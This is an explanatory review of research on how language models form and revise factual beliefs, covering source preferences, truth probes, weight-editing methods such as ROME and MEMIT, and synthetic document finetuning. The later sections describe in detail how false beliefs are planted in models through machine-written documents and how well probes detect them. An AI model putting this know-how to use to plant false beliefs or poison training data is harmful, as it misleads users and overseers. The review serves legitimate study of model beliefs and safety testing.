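The seven-billion-weight Llama 2 favored the newspaper version over the novelistic one in 63.9% of cases and over the social media version in 60.7%. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers. The model favored correctly spelled text over text with errors such as "hiyer edukashun" 59.5% of the time. Its preference for newspapers over novels varied widely by type of fact, at 80.1% for birth dates but only 55.0% for employers. It still favored newspapers 64.8% of the time when the researchers wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, so the preference wasn't due to a match between the training text and the test.

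Other English and Chinese models showed the same tendencies to different degrees, and in one family the preference for newspapers over social media grew as the models got larger. Even when the texts didn't conflict, Llama 2 learned details faster from formal biographies, written in a newspaper or scientific style, and ended up answering more questions about them correctly.

Li and colleagues suggest that these preferences, which resemble good judgment about sources, come from agreement between documents in the training text. Claims in newspapers may ordinarily match other documents more often than claims in novels do. A model could learn that a formal style goes with claims that recur elsewhere, and then give more weight to claims written in that style.

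To test this, the researchers invented newspapers, so that the sources had no existing reputation, and divided them into groups A and B. Some biographies began with the name of one of these newspapers, and those from group A contradicted those from group B. For some people, the corpus also contained biographies with no named source, and the researchers controlled how many of these agreed with each group. For the people in the test, the corpus contained only one biography from each group.

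When the additional biographies supported both groups equally, the model favored each group's claims about the people in the test about half the time. When most of the additional biographies supported group A, the model also favored group A's claims about the people in the test, although no other document supported those claims. It must have learned from the additional biographies which newspapers tended to agree with the majority. It could also do this when the sources differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000, which takes more than recognizing a familiar name.

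Li and colleagues used the same method to undo the preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared after they fine-tuned the model on text in which neutral biographies supported the two styles equally. When neutral biographies supported the novelistic version nine times as often as the newspaper version, the model favored novels.

None of these people exist, so the model had no facts about them to follow. Yet it learned to favor some sources over others, even on claims it had no other way of checking. Agreement with the majority was enough to produce what looks like a preference for reliable reports. The experiments with mathematics suggest that a model may also favor true answers because they follow a pattern and errors do not. Both mechanisms can lead a model to the truth without access to the facts when the text has the right structure, but they also favor a false story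 that is both consistent and widely repeated.

Li and colleagues only fine-tuned existing models, because training new ones to test their explanation would have been too expensive. Their evidence that agreement can create and reverse a preference is therefore stronger than their evidence that it created the models' original preference for newspapers.

### Internal signs of truth

A model may also keep track of which statements are true. Researchers look for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones. Such probes often succeed. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a probe could succeed even if the model has no grasp of truth beyond what the text repeats.

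Researchers trained very small models on sequences that each contained two claims, such as a country's capital and a person's nationality. Both claims were correct in most sequences, and both had random answers in the rest. A model that detects an error in the first claim can therefore predict the second better by lowering its confidence in the usual answer. The models memorized the usual answers within about 1,000 training steps. A probe could not separate the correct sequences from the corrupted ones until about 7,500 steps, and the models began to lower their confidence after an error at around the same time.

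In these experiments, "true" meant only that an answer usually followed its subject in the training text. If the text had usually paired France with Rome, the model would have learned "Rome" as the answer and the probe would have classified it as true. Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible origin of truth signals. An eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 behaved similarly. After two false statements, it assigned the correct answer to the next question less than a quarter of the probability it assigned after two true ones.

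This explanation assumes that false statements tend to occur together. Ravfogel and colleagues support the assumption with news articles, in which events labeled "certainly false" appeared together about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels usually mark events that the article itself presents as not having happened, such as a canceled strike. An accurate article can contain several of these events, so the figure is weaker evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text than it appears to be.

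*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) tested the effect of this grouping by training models on arithmetic from invented writers. Probes separated true from false answers consistently across operations only when some writers were generally reliable. When each writer was right about different operations, the results were erratic. The probes' success therefore depended on how true answers were grouped by writer, much as the models' preferences depended on grouping in Li and colleagues' experiments.

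Even when a model gives the correct answer, contradictory training text can still affect its other behavior. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false documents and then on truthful corrections. They tested the models with a game in which choosing the right card depended on knowing a capital city. The corrections restored the models' factual answers but not the card choices that depended on them.

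## Editing a fact in the model's weights

Weight editing changes a model after training, whereas the experiments described so far changed the text it trained on. An experimenter alters a small part of the weights so that the model gives a different answer about one fact, then asks other questions to see what else has changed. This takes far less computing than retraining, so researchers have been able to test thousands of edits. How much such a test can reveal about sensitivity depends on what an edit changes and what it leaves in place.

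### Keys and values

Each layer of a language model consists mainly of an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. The feed-forward part turns the token's internal state into a list of numbers, k, and multiplies that list by a matrix of weights, W. The layer then adds the result, v = Wk, to the state for later layers to use. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats this multiplication as a lookup in which k is a key that identifies a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and v is a value that carries what the model has stored about it.

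To find out where the lookup happens, they used a method called causal tracing:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all its internal states.
2. Run the prompt again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one internal state to its original value, and measure how much of the lost probability comes back.

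They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward parts accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reaches the end of its name.

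Causal tracing doesn't single out one layer. *But is it really in Rome*, a LessWrong post, points out that the procedure restores ten feed-forward layers together, and that the effect is spread over several of them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) also reports surprising differences between the results of causal tracing and those of editing. A successful edit to a layer is therefore weak evidence that the model had stored the fact there.

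### Writing a new value

Meng and colleagues call their editing method ROME, for rank-one model editing. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, an experimenter first needs the tower's key, k\*. The program puts "Eiffel Tower" after 50 short random openings, reads off the key at the last token of the name each time, and takes the average. It then searches for a new value, v\*, that makes the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome". The search carries a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. Finally, the program changes the matrix:

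Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

W is the old matrix and Ŵ is the new one. The term v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the output the experimenter wants for k\* and the output the layer currently gives. C summarizes the keys the layer ordinarily receives and is estimated from a sample of Wikipedia. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The change is called "rank-one" because it is one column multiplied by one row.

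The formula also determines how much the edit affects other subjects, which have their own keys. Suppose for simplicity that C is the identity matrix and each key has only two numbers. If the tower's key is (1, 0), the output for a subject with the key (0, 1) doesn't change. A subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change meant for the tower. The edit therefore spreads to subjects whose keys resemble the tower's, whether or not the new fact is relevant to them.

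ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, handles many together and spreads the changes over several layers. For each layer it computes the update

Δ = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K are the keys of all the facts to be changed and the columns of M are the values wanted for them. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains the difference: ROME requires the new value to come out exactly, while MEMIT only makes the total squared error small, which is what allows it to solve for a whole batch. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, reports that it copes with a hundred times as many edits as other methods.

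Damage still builds up when experimenters make edits one after another. In tests on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did, but that MEMIT's effect on neighboring facts grew steadily worse. To limit such damage, *AlphaEdit* (2024) puts the keys for knowledge that should stay the same into a matrix K₀ and builds a projection P that removes the part of any update Δ that would affect those keys. Since ΔPK₀ = 0, the edited matrix W + ΔP is guaranteed to give the same output as W for every key in K₀, but not for other keys.

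### The tower in Rome

Meng and colleagues use this edit as their main example. After a single rank-one change, GPT-J applied the new location in prompts very different from the sentence that defined the edit. Given a prompt about travelling from Berlin to the tower, it continued as if the journey led to Rome. Given a prompt about what was near the tower, it suggested places in Rome before it had mentioned the city. They take this as evidence that the edit changed the model's knowledge and didn't just teach it to repeat a sentence.

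*But is it really in Rome* tested the same edit further, mostly in GPT-2, and found that it worked only when the words "Eiffel Tower" appeared in the prompt. When a prompt started from Rome and left the model to fill in the landmark, it wrote about the Colosseum. When a prompt started from Paris, the model still placed the tower there, so the city it gave for the tower depended on which name came first.

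This follows from the formula, because the edit changed what the layer returns for the tower's key, and a prompt about Paris produces a different key. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that such edits work in one direction, so "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and the same fact stated the other way round need separate edits. An edit can also fail when the prompt describes the subject instead of naming it. After an edit that changed a French actress's mother tongue to English, the model's output was "English" when the prompt gave her name, but still "French" when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

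The edit could also change the model's answers about unrelated subjects. The post quotes another project in which researchers edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome. When they then gave it the prompt "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", it continued with "Rome".

### CounterFact

To score edits in bulk, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false claims with test prompts for each. Its three main measures are as follows:

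- Success is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.
- The paraphrase score is the same measure on reworded prompts.
- The neighborhood score covers similar subjects for which the old answer is still right, such as the Louvre after an edit to the Eiffel Tower. It is the share of prompts on which the old answer still has the higher probability.

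The table gives results, in percent, for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. The MEND method trains a second network to turn an ordinary training step into a more local change.

| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
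| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |

The unedited model already preferred the false answer in 22% of cases, so the edit had no true belief to overturn there. The comparison is also lenient, since an edit would count as a success even if the model gave "Rome" a probability of 0.02 and "Paris" 0.01. ROME's edits far exceeded this minimum, with the new answer's probability averaging 97.9 percentage points above the old one's on the original prompts and 62.7 points above it on paraphrases.

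A more serious gap is that none of the three scores measures whether the model also changes other facts that follow from the edit. Success and paraphrase cover only the edited fact, and the neighborhood score covers facts that should stay the same. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome could score 100 on all three and still say that the tower overlooks the Seine.

### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark, RippleEdits, to fill this gap. It draws on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and contains 2,000 edits that add recent facts, 1,000 that falsify random facts, and 1,000 that falsify facts about popular subjects. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average, built from six criteria. The table illustrates four of the criteria with an edit that gives the musician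 Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores are GPT-2 XL's accuracy in percent, averaged over the three sets of edits.

| Criterion | What the model should do after the edit | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Name Prince as Carminowe's sibling | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Compositionality I | Give Carminowe's profession as that of a sibling of Prince | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
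| Compositionality II | Name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Relation specificity | Give the same answer as before about Prince's mother | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The other two criteria are subject aliasing, which tests whether the edit holds when the question uses "Prince Roger Nelson" instead of "Prince", and preservation, which tests whether the model still names Tyka as Prince's sister. Aliasing was easy, with scores of at least 86.8% in every setting. Preservation scores for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL were 100%, 20% and 100% on the three sets, but there was only about one preservation question for every two edits.

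Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded and only questions whose underlying facts the model knew beforehand, so the failures weren't simply due to missing knowledge. Across methods and models, average accuracy was between 38% and 66%, but the two easier criteria raise these averages. On popular subjects, MEMIT with GPT-2 XL averaged 49.6% overall but only about 24% on the four criteria in the table. Logical generalization was especially poor for popular subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, its accuracy was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because changing a fact about something famous has more consequences.

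The researchers got the best results without changing any weights. They put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and asked the same questions. On a version of LLaMA with seven billion weights, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average.

They also examined 200 failed questions for each model and method. When ROME failed on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of cases. In 45% it avoided answering, with replies such as "unknown", and in 34.5% it gave another wrong answer or unrelated text. So in most failures the model did not simply keep its old belief. However, the sample seems to include questions whose old answer was still correct, and giving that answer would not count as a failure. The share of old answers may be higher among questions whose answer should have changed.

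### Why some consequences follow and others don't

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a way to predict which related answers would change. They compared gradients, which show how each weight affects the probability of an answer:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(answer to x), ∇P(answer to y))

Here x is the edited fact and y is a related one. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The measure correlated with success on RippleEdits questions whose answers should change, with a coefficient as high as 0.85, but showed no significant correlation on questions whose answers should stay the same.

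An edit that spreads through shared weights will also spread to prompts where the new answer is logically wrong. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the plain and negated sentences were very similar, so raising the probability of "Syria" in one raised it in the other. When asked which language he speaks, models tended to say "Syria" instead of "Arabic". Edits in one language carried over poorly to another, where gradient similarity was close to zero. Qin and colleagues stress that they found a correlation between gradient similarity and the spread of edits, and have not shown that one causes the other.

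Later methods have tried to control both kinds of change. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on RippleEdits with GPT-J. It measured propagation, the share of related facts that changed as they should, and damage, the share of facts that the model had right before the edit and should have kept but lost.

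| Method | Propagation (%) | Damage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| MEMIT | 58.2 | 65.9 |
| PMET | 58.9 | 66.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| GLAME | 68.2 | 54.5 |

AlphaEdit propagated changes better than ROME but did more damage near the edited fact, despite its projection. One likely reason is that these nearby facts weren't among the keys it protected. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to plan the edit, did best on both measures and still lost more than half of the facts it should have kept. (Some researchers call this damage itself the ripple effect. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, use the term that way and report severe effects on 16.51% of unrelated facts with a leading method.)

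Huang and colleagues report that their own method improved propagation and preservation by at least 7.0%. Before changing any weights, it uses logical rules to list related facts that should change and others that should stay, plans new values for the first group together with the edit, and rejects edits that look risky. This may well be a better way to update a model, but it is a poorer test of what the model would infer, because the experimenter has already worked out some of the consequences and included them in the edit.

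### When nobody knows what should follow

All these scores require knowing the right answers after an edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that these answers are often unknown. It lists twelve problems, and the most important here is that one changed fact can be compatible with many possible worlds. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be many possible new homes and little reason to assume one over another. Lewis's ordering of worlds by similarity settles some of these cases but leaves others open.

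The tower example raises the same difficulty, because the edit "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome" doesn't specify whether the tower moved last month or has stood there since 1889. Someone who climbed it in 1950 would have seen the Seine in the first case and the Tiber in the second, so a benchmark that marks either answer wrong relies on an assumption that isn't in the edit.

Three of the other problems make matters worse:

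- An edit has no context. In ordinary life people learn a claim from some source, and they believe a reference book more readily than a stranger. An edit supplies neither a source nor any supporting evidence.
- The right conclusion depends on background beliefs. Two reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same news, so scoring a model's inferences requires knowing what else it believes.
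- Many consequences are only probable. On learning that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, one should revise the chance that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much.

RippleEdits avoids much of this by choosing relations with firm rules, such as siblings sharing a mother. Even that rule fails for half-siblings.

To get a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions, Hase and colleagues built a small world in which the right answers can be calculated. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences, partly based on Wikidata, about people and things whose properties depend on one another. Where someone studied, for example, affects that person's likely occupation. They trained a model with 83 million weights on these sentences and gave the same data to an ideal Bayesian reasoner, a program that revises its probabilities by the rules of probability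 theory. Its estimate of a person's occupation is

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(person attended school)

Editing one fact should also change the beliefs that depend on it. Suppose that 80% of people from school A and 10% of people from school B become architects. A reasoner who is 95% sure that Arthur went to A, and otherwise thinks he went to B, should put the probability that he is an architect at 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.765. If new evidence makes the reasoner 95% sure that Arthur went to B, that probability should fall to 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.135.

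Hase and colleagues edited the trained model by fine-tuning a rank-one change to its feed-forward matrices, a method that earlier work had found competitive with ROME. Every edit changed the target fact. But the model's agreement with the ideal reasoner on dependent facts fell from 93% to 76% across all edits, and from 97% to 1% where the edit should have changed the most likely answer to the dependent question. In those cases, the average gap between the model's probabilities and the reasoner's rose from 0.34 to 0.59. Answers about other people hardly changed. In one example, the edited model gave the new university for Grace Stone Coates but still gave her occupation as Hollywood producer, whereas the reasoner's answer changed to politician.

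The 1% figure is based on an unusual standard. The formula has no term for sentences that state Coates's own occupation, although the model was trained on such sentences. A person who had read several times that she was a Hollywood producer would sensibly go on believing it after learning that she had attended a different university. The result shows that the edit didn't pass through the dependency between schools and occupations, but it is weaker evidence that the model was wrong to keep its answer. The model was also too small to have learned what words such as "not" and "or" mean, as its probabilities showed even before the edits. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

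### A changed belief and unchanged evidence

Suppose a surgeon could alter a single memory to make a retired geography teacher believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Her later answers about rivers and train tickets would show how her beliefs are connected. They wouldn't show what she would have believed if the tower had been in Rome, because she would then have read different books and formed the belief without surgery. *But is it really in Rome* also compares ROME to brain surgery.

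A fact normally affects a model's answers through the text people write about it. An edit changes the model directly, while the tower and the text about it stay the same. The experiment therefore tests what the model would infer if it believed that the tower was in Rome. It doesn't test sensitivity, which concerns whether the model would believe this if the tower were actually there.

Editing results alone cannot show whether a model's weights came from a procedure that responds to what encyclopedias contain. In the earlier example, two files of weights are identical, but only one came from such a procedure. Editing works only on the weights, so every edit has the same effect on both files.

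The leftover evidence also affects how to judge a failed edit. The edited weights still encode what the model learned from accounts of the Seine, the 1889 fair and the hotels nearby. If the teacher found herself believing that the tower was in Rome while remembering all of that, the reasonable course might be to doubt the new belief. A model that still outputs "the Seine" has kept a claim that its training text supported well. A thoroughly rewritten corpus, by contrast, would contain no such support.

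One could argue that edits still bear indirectly on sensitivity, because the sensitivity condition applies only to beliefs. A belief, in the sense used here, includes a disposition to reason from the claim. If changing "Paris" to "Rome" leaves every related answer as it was, then perhaps "Paris" was only a stored phrase that the model never reasoned from, and there was no belief to be sensitive or insensitive.

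This inference may be wrong, because the editing method could be at fault. ROME searches for a vector that makes the model produce the word "Rome" after a prompt about the tower's location. That vector need not resemble what the model would have stored after reading about a tower in Rome, so the new claim could be a mere phrase even if the old one was not. The result for prompts supports this suspicion, since LLaMA could draw many of the right conclusions when the new fact was in the prompt but failed when ROME had written the fact into its weights. LLaMA could reason from the claim, but the edit didn't make the claim available for that reasoning.

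Related answers may also stay the same after an edit because the model learned them separately. It may have learned from one document that the tower is in Paris and from another that it overlooks the Seine. Both could be genuine beliefs without either depending on the other, just as a person can learn a friend's street and telephone code separately.

Hase and colleagues list three possible reasons for a failed edit: a poor editing method, a model that can't keep its beliefs consistent, or a model that imitates its training text without aiming at consistency. They also doubt that forcing a model to predict the new fact for a few training steps would trigger any ability it has to revise beliefs, since ordinary training never requires it to adjust its other beliefs to fit new information.

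To narrow down why related answers fail to change after an edit, an experimenter could give the same model the same false claim in two ways, once through an edit and once through training on documents that present it in context. If the related answers changed only after training on the documents, the problem would be the edit. The experiment with the invented country of Andoria suggests that this could happen, because the model's ability to combine a new fact with others depended heavily on how the training text presented that fact.

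## Fine-tuning on documents from a fictional world

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared weight editing with training on documents, using 24 false claims and Llama 3.3 70B. They also tried telling the model in a prompt that a claim was true.

Their documents came from a method called synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model further on machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Rowan Wang and colleagues introduced this version of the method in April 2025, on a blog of the AI company Anthropic. Safety researchers are interested in SDF because they may want a model to hold a false belief during a test, and they need to know whether the model really believes it. SDF is also relevant to sensitivity, because the model gets the claim from text, as it usually gets facts.

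### Writing the world

SDF begins by settling what a one-sentence edit leaves open, such as when the Eiffel Tower got to Rome:

1. The researchers prepare a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and likely consequences.
2. A language model lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It then comes up with particular documents of each kind and writes them.
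3. The language model criticizes and revises each document.
4. The researchers put the same short marker at the start of every document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. They train an existing chat model to predict the text of this mixture, much as in pretraining.

One description presents an invented discovery that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related by Fibonacci ratios. It includes a discoverer, a study of 14 million trades, brain scans that explain the effect, and a Swiss hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23% when it accounted for the effect. A model trained on documents based on this description learns the claim together with the evidence for it.

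The marker and the web pages are meant to keep the model from bringing up the claim everywhere. The model is trained to predict only the text after the marker. It can therefore learn to expect such documents after the marker and still absorb their content.

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 web pages and 40,000 synthetic documents. The synthetic documents were about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, and cost about $80 per claim. Models usually began to answer in line with the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the least plausible claims needed the most. The documents worked better when they agreed with the description and stated its content plainly, while looking realistic mattered much less.

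### Four classes of false claim

The researchers grouped the claims by how difficult they expected implanting them to be. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends.

| Class | Example of a false claim | What the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
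| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of the actual event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |

For the prompting arm, another model wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. For the editing arm, they used AlphaEdit, which is designed to change a fact while protecting other knowledge. It takes single sentences with a subject and an object, so they had to break each description into many short edits.

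AlphaEdit did badly on nearly everything. An edited model often learned one detail of the story but not the rest, and adding more rewordings of each edit didn't consistently help. This was partly because of the format of the edits. An edit such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't indicate which amendment it concerns, so the model can't connect it with the other edits. But if the sentence includes the context, the key that AlphaEdit computes for the subject also encodes the surrounding words. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which was designed for simpler facts.

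Edits often leave related answers unchanged, but the same model could draw consequences from a false claim after fine-tuning on many documents about it. The failure of an edit therefore doesn't show that the model was unable to reason from the claim. Edits also don't seem to fail because they change the weights too little. SDF normally trained small added matrices of rank 64, but rank-one matrices also implanted claims strongly after ten passes through the documents.

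### A hotter oven

Most recipes bake cakes at about 350°F (177°C). One implanted claim was that 450°F (232°C) is the standard temperature. If a model believes this, the belief should affect more than its answer to "At what temperature should I bake a cake?", so Slocum and colleagues tested its use in three ways:

- Practical tasks: the model writes code for a smart oven, or a web page with a recipe.
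- Causal implications: it answers a question about something that the claim would affect, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries, without any mention of the claim.
- Fermi estimates: it makes a rough calculation several steps removed from the claim. Bakeries with hotter ovens might replace them sooner, for instance, and so need a larger maintenance budget.

Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one. Models trained with SDF used the implanted claims in all three kinds of test, although less often in practical tasks when the claim was egregious. Prompted models did about as well. The belief about gravity even affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. All the documents were in English, but the models gave answers consistent with the claims just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.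 Weight edits, by contrast, had carried over poorly between languages.

These scores leave out answers that the judge found ambiguous, so they cover only answers in which the model took a clear position. The judge may also have given credit for mentioning a claim when the reasoning made little use of it. In one test, the models estimated the tuition income of graduate programs that combine psychology and finance. The prompted model cited the invented Fibonacci effect and estimated $23 million, while the edited model ignored the effect and estimated $23.4 million. The SDF model estimated $66 million, but $12.7 million of that was income from research partnerships that it added without explanation. It is hard to tell from such figures how much the belief affected the estimates.

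### Under challenge

A model that readily uses a claim might still drop it when someone objects. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment to remove protections for abortion, with 59% against. In the implanted version, it passed by 52% to 48%. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. The SDF model still said the amendment had passed, while the prompted and edited models gave the real result.

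The pattern was similar across the 24 claims. This warning lowered belief only slightly in SDF models but substantially in prompted ones. When the researchers showed SDF models a text containing the false claim and asked what was wrong with the text, the models usually missed the claim unless it was among the least plausible. In four-turn debates against Claude 4 Sonnet, SDF models mostly kept to their claims, while prompted models often gave them up.

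The debates may have been an easier test than they sound. In the published debate with the SDF model about Kansas, the challenger mainly argued that such a narrow vote could hardly have changed the law so quickly. But an amendment that wins by four points still passes, so the SDF model had no good reason to back down. The prompted model's response is more telling, because it faced much the same arguments and ended by apologizing for a story that didn't add up.

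Slocum and colleagues also implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and tried four ways of making it reason more, up to about 1,200 tokens. None consistently weakened the claims. In one case the model noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes, compared the two temperatures, and settled on the implanted 450°F. Across the topics tested, models switched sides while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suspect that training in reasoning doesn't reward models for questioning what they firmly believe.

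Another test makes it less likely that SDF models were only playing along. The researchers told a copy of the model without SDF training to pretend that a claim was true, then described situations in which acting on it would harm someone. The pretending model dropped the subtle and before-cutoff claims much more often than the SDF model did.

Evidence in the prompt had a far stronger effect than argument. When the researchers inserted a search result that gave the true account in full, belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. But when they gave the original model a search result with the false account, for most classes it moved about as far toward that account as the SDF models had moved toward the truth. Both kinds of model give great weight to an authoritative document in the prompt, so the drop doesn't show that the SDF models had represented the implanted claims as false all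 along.

### Two kinds of probe

Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of belief inside the models. Their linear probes computed a score from the model's activations at one layer:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations at the end of a statement, and the probe learns the list of numbers w and the number b from examples. A positive score means "true". The list w defines a direction, and the score depends on how far the activations lie along it.

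The researchers trained the ordinary probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated topics, such as whether a certain Colombian airline was a company. They then applied it to pairs of statements about an implanted topic, such as the true statement that cakes bake at 350°F and the implanted one that they bake at 450°F. They counted a success for the implanted claim only when the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false.

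Both SDF and prompting often reversed the probe's verdicts, except on the most egregious claims. But the prompted models were the ones that dropped their claims when challenged, so a reversed verdict isn't enough to show a stable belief and may show only what the model is temporarily treating as true.

The adversarial probe had a harder task, but its training examples included implanted claims, labeled by whether they were really true. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. They wanted to find a direction that would distinguish implanted falsehoods in general from true statements, whether implanted or not.

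It found most of them. It missed only SDF claims in the two most plausible classes: all of those about events after the cutoff, and three of the five about events before it.

Plausibility probably matters because of what else the model has learned. A false claim about gravity contradicts a great deal of physics, and the model may encode that conflict. But nothing the model learned before its cutoff shows whether Indonesia withdrew its application in January 2025. True and false reports of that event would look much alike to any reader who had only the report, so the probe would have to find a difference in the documents themselves.

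When the researchers broke the probe's direction into simpler features, some had to do with false statements and conspiracy theories, as one would expect. Others had to do with hypothetical scenarios, or with whether something was normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than web pages do, and a probe could use that difference even if the model fully believed the claim. The researchers included implanted true claims to prevent this, which seems to have made a difference. When they left those claims out, the probe caught more of the before-cutoff claims, although it still largely missed two.

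Slocum and colleagues describe the claims that escaped detection as linearly indistinguishable from real knowledge. This is slightly stronger than the test supports, because the probe was trained on other topics, and a direction specific to one claim could still distinguish it from real knowledge. Five claims in a class is also a small sample.

### Why variety helps

To see what made SDF work, the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different instructions used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the original description. Using more varied documents made little difference on direct questions but greatly improved results on tests of indirect use. This fits the earlier finding about Andoria, where models could repeat plainly stated facts but not combine them.

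In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with fictional events that don't contradict real facts. A language model generated 100 events and a structured fact sheet for each, then used the fact sheets to write documents in five styles: news, social media, encyclopedia, corporate and blog. The researchers trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text, and tested them with multiple-choice questions.

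Models trained on the fact sheets improved least on the questions, even though the sheets list every detail without padding and the models soon predicted their text almost perfectly. Models trained on the varied documents improved more, but the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of having more text. There were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so the models saw each sheet many more times.

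As a control, researchers in the same study trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on documents covering two-thirds of the events and tested it on questions about all of them. Accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on the events covered in the documents and from 30.5% to 43.4% on the others. The gains were 13.4 and 12.9 points, so training on documents about a particular event seems to have added only about half a point.

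The questions may partly explain this. Many offered silly alternatives, and "Western and Eastern" was a choice in nearly a third of the questions, so a model could improve by learning what sort of answer such questions have. The invented events may also have been too similar. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models learned mainly general features of the fictional text and few individual facts.

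This shows that an untrained model may be too weak a baseline, though it doesn't invalidate the results for SDF, where models repeated specific details such as the 52–48 vote. If a model trained on the cake documents gives a high estimate for oven maintenance, a useful comparison would be the estimate from a model trained on 40,000 documents about Kansas.

### The claim in the prompt

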